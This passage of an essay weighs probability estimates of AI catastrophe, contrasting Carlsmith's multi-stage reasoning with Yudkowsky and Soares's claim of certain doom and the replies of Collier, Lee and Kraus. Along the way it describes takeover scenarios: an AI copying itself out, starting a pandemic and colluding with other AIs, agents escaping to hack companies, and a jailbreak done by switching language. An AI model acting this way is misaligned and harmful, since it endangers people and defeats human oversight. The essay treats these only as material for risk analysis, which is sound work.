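Carlsmith's method has the opposite weakness, because humanity could lose power in a way that skips one of his steps, for example if somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. For this reason he calls his figure a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two. Dung therefore suggests treating an argument like Carlsmith's as a lower bound on the risk and a list of survival stories as an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.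 But they are true bounds only if the individual probabilities are right. A forecaster who gives step 3 far too high a probability could easily get a "lower bound" above the real risk.

### How multiplying can mislead

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction market prices implied about 75 percent.

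In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this forecast to show how people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He describes three errors. People forget that there may be other routes to the same result. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, and even ten stages at 80 percent each, which may sound generous, multiply to only 11 percent. And they fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. Someone who had seen Trump win four times, for example, would have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought.

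This last error can be large. Suppose that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of four safeguards has a 90 percent chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. On average, each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of failing, and a careless forecaster multiplies four of these to get 6.25 percent. The right answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.328, or 33 percent.

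If three safeguards have already failed, control is almost certainly hard, and the fourth has about a 90 percent chance of failing too.

Both estimates of AI risk are open to this error, even though one lists ways to be destroyed and the other lists ways to survive. In each case the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen before humanity is lost, so middling guesses and extra stages lower the estimate. If the moderate optimist split alignment into two separate methods and gave each a 50 percent chance, the risk would halve to 3.1 percent without any new evidence.

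Carlsmith knew about the problem and checked his result with a shorter version of the argument. He gave a 65 percent chance that people could build the systems, 35 percent that safe ones would be much harder to build, and 20 percent that the unsafe ones would cause a catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6 percent, close to the result of the longer version. The agreement is only slightly reassuring, since he had already worked out the longer version and was trying to be consistent.

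Multiplying probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier events into account. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to calling the method a fallacy, and one recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting tournament used it all the time. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people can also err in the other direction. Someone who lists many separate routes to an event, slightly overestimates each, and adds them up can make the event look almost inevitable. Ten routes to disaster at 10 percent each add up to 100 percent. If the routes are independent and each really has a 3 percent chance, the chance of disaster is 26 percent.

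### The claim that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". By a superintelligence they mean an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. This is the thesis of their book, as quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), and they don't try to estimate a probability by multiplying.

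This claim is conditional, so it can be true even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. An unconditional claim would be that AI will kill everyone whatever people do. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, which would be pointless if the outcome were already settled. Their condition also allows that people might one day build a superintelligence safely, with very different methods and a much better understanding.

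Yudkowsky has sometimes come close to the unconditional claim. In a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, he called survival "unattainable". He also told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. The book's thesis alone does not support that figure. Even if superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, a 20 percent chance that governments would prevent anyone from building it in Roose's lifetime would reduce his chance of dying this way to 80 percent.

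As Kraus and other reviewers describe it, the argument for the thesis has roughly these steps:

1. Physics allows superintelligence, and companies have strong reasons to build it.
2. Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody can read those numbers and tell how it will behave.
3. A system that learns to succeed also learns to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program acts as if it wants to win.
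4. Those goals won't be the ones its developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and the result was people who crave ice cream.
5. Keeping humans alive will not be the most efficient way to achieve such strange goals.
6. A superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as a modern army would defeat cavalry from 1825.
7. Developers can't learn from their mistakes, because the first serious one would kill everybody.

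Aeroplanes and nuclear weapons support only the first of these steps.

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict how the disaster would end, though they accept that they can't predict how it would unfold. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their comparison with an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can work out where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but everyone knows the ice will melt. Similarly, it is safe to predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, even without knowing which numbers will win.

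An outcome can indeed be easier to predict than the events that lead to it. We can be confident that the ice will melt because nearly every way the molecules could move leads to melting, and because people have seen it happen countless times. In a lottery with ten million tickets and one prize, the odds follow from the rules. A similar argument about AI would be that nearly all possible goals are bad for people. As with the orthogonality thesis, however, this doesn't settle which goals real systems will have, because developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems on human writing and try to correct the ones that behave badly. The prediction depends on how well this works, and we have no long record of superintelligences to check it against.

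### What certainty has to exclude

Catastrophe is certain only if every alternative has no chance. The book's thesis assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence, which sets aside both plateaus and leaves alignment, oversight and rivalry between AIs. If each of these three had a 10 percent chance of saving humanity after the others had failed, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.9³, or about 73 percent. For a 99.5 percent chance of catastrophe, each could have only about a 0.17 percent chance of working.

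Yudkowsky would probably object to dividing the question up like this, because a superintelligence far enough ahead of humanity might defeat every safeguard at once. The objection has merit, but it makes the conclusion depend on how far ahead the AI would be and how suddenly it would get there. Reviewers have mostly criticized the book on these two points.

Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that certain doom requires a sharp jump in AI's abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe. But if AI improves gradually, developers can study each system and apply what they learn to a slightly stronger one. Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's book barely defends the idea of a jump.

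Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on one. The book's online supplement, quoted in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that developers must align an AI before it can kill everyone, and that the alignment must still hold once it can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier techniques to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Max Harms defends them similarly in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, arguing that if a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, people may learn something useful but will still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.

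Yudkowsky and Harms are right that there would be a first dangerous system even if progress were gradual, just as a town that adds one tonne at a time to the load on a bridge will still reach the load that breaks it. But the bridge may creak first, and engineers who have measured how it bends under 49 tonnes know quite a lot about how it will behave under 50. Yudkowsky and Harms would also have to show that nothing learned from the previous system would be useful.

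Both sides can point to evidence from existing AI. The book describes how companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and users found in 2024 that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusal. Collier responds that many safeguards have worked. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious in 2023 for its jealous outburst at Roose, but such open hostility is now extremely rare. Collier agrees that today's techniques may not work on much more capable systems. The failures so far are a good reason to expect more, but they don't show that every safeguard must fail.

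### Would the AI win?

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee accepts that people are on a path to superhuman AI and that nobody can reliably control its goals, but he doubts that intelligence would give it enough power to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. Lee finds this hard to reconcile with their view that some systems, such as evolution, are too complex to predict in detail "no matter how clever you are". If living things are that hard to predict, even a superintelligence would need experiments, which take time and often fail.

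Lee also thinks that chess, a favourite comparison of theirs, is misleading. Chess players can see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments have and would not know everything they were doing. Fermi, Szilard and the codebreaker Alan Turing helped the Allies win a war, but none of them took power from the less brilliant politicians they worked for. A person can also avoid a humiliating loss to a chess program by running a copy of it and following its advice. Similarly, Lee expects people to have the help of AI systems almost as capable as the one that went wrong.

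Kraus summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's answers to most of this. They think a superintelligence would learn as much as possible from existing data and simulations, design its technology to tolerate errors, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They also doubt that other AI systems would help people, because nobody would know how to control those systems either, and the systems might cooperate with one another against humanity.

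These answers make a takeover more plausible, but not certain. Faster laboratories would still have to wait for some experiments to finish. If people couldn't align any of the AI systems, the systems might make a pact against humanity, but they might also reach a stalemate of the kind Dung describes. Lee's examples aren't conclusive either, because Fermi and Turing had no wish to seize power and couldn't copy themselves.

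Kraus adds that the world will change before anyone builds a superintelligence. Three chapters of the book follow Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis and then steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Its makers do almost no safety testing, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects it of causing the plague. Kraus finds this seriously implausible in a world where AI has become so capable. Events in 2026 partly support him. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis that November, and by then people already knew that AI agents had broken loose and hacked several companies. However, a more capable AI might hide its actions better, and people who know about one attack may still be unable to prevent the next.

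Kraus considers AI's help with safety research perhaps the strongest reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve the problem alone would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a middle stage, in which AI is capable enough to produce useful ideas and safe enough to work with. He also suggests that cheaper AI models could read a more powerful system's messages and outputs for signs of a plot.

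Most of these objections are themselves arguments from possibility. Progress might be gradual, rival AIs might protect people, and safety research might succeed in time. Any one of these possibilities is enough to refute the claim that catastrophe is certain. To show that the risk is low, the critics would need to show that one of these outcomes is likely. Kraus recognises this and says it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

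### Expert error and predictions of doom

Predictions of doom should be discounted for possible error as much as confident reassurances are. They also concern a technology's effects, which forecasters in Wise's study predicted less accurately than the technology itself. Carlsmith had similar doubts about his own estimate of the risk, which was much lower. He thought the scenario was a very specific way for things to go, and that such visions are usually wrong. He also worried that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it.

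Yudkowsky's record is another reason for caution. His prediction about nanotechnology failed, and Collier notes that he also expected AI to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, whereas it has spent years in between. For years he was also highly sceptical of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, which he has since admitted was a mistake. But Garfinkel points out that many other experts are very concerned about AI too, and their concern doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's record.

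A figure of 99.5 percent leaves almost no room for a mistake in the argument. Suppose that catastrophe is certain if the argument is sound and has a 50 percent chance if it is flawed. The overall chance can be 99.5 percent only if the argument has no more than a 1 percent chance of being flawed:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

Few arguments about a technology that doesn't exist yet deserve that much trust, especially when informed people disagree about several of the steps.

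### Rejecting certainty without accepting the risk

Someone can give the argument far less trust than this and still be left with a large risk. Suppose a reader thinks that it has a 90 percent chance of being flawed and that the chance of catastrophe is only 1 percent if it is. The total is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, or about 11 percent.

This reader rejects the book's thesis almost completely but still gets an 11 percent chance of catastrophe, and nobody would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. Most of the 11 percent comes from the 10 percent chance that the argument is sound. A reader who puts that chance at 0.1 percent gets a total of about 1.1 percent.

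Several of the book's critics take a position like this. Collier would accept that there is an "unacceptably high chance" that everyone will die, but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that current techniques will necessarily fail. Kraus writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, whose title abbreviates the book's, finds the thesis unpersuasive but would happily recommend the book to the public. A post quoted in *IABIED Misc. Discussion Thread* complains that reviewers who consider the risk of extinction significant often list their disagreements with the book without first saying how alarming the situation is.

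The difference between a high risk and a certain one affects what people should do. A programme of testing and monitoring that cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 percent would save more than 400 million lives in expectation. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the same programme would save nobody unless it also stopped people from building superintelligence. They want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier reports that more mainstream safety organisations think such policies would wreck the world economy and mean giving up useful research. A ban might still be the best policy at a risk of 10 percent, but its supporters would have to compare its harms and its chances of working with those of the alternatives.
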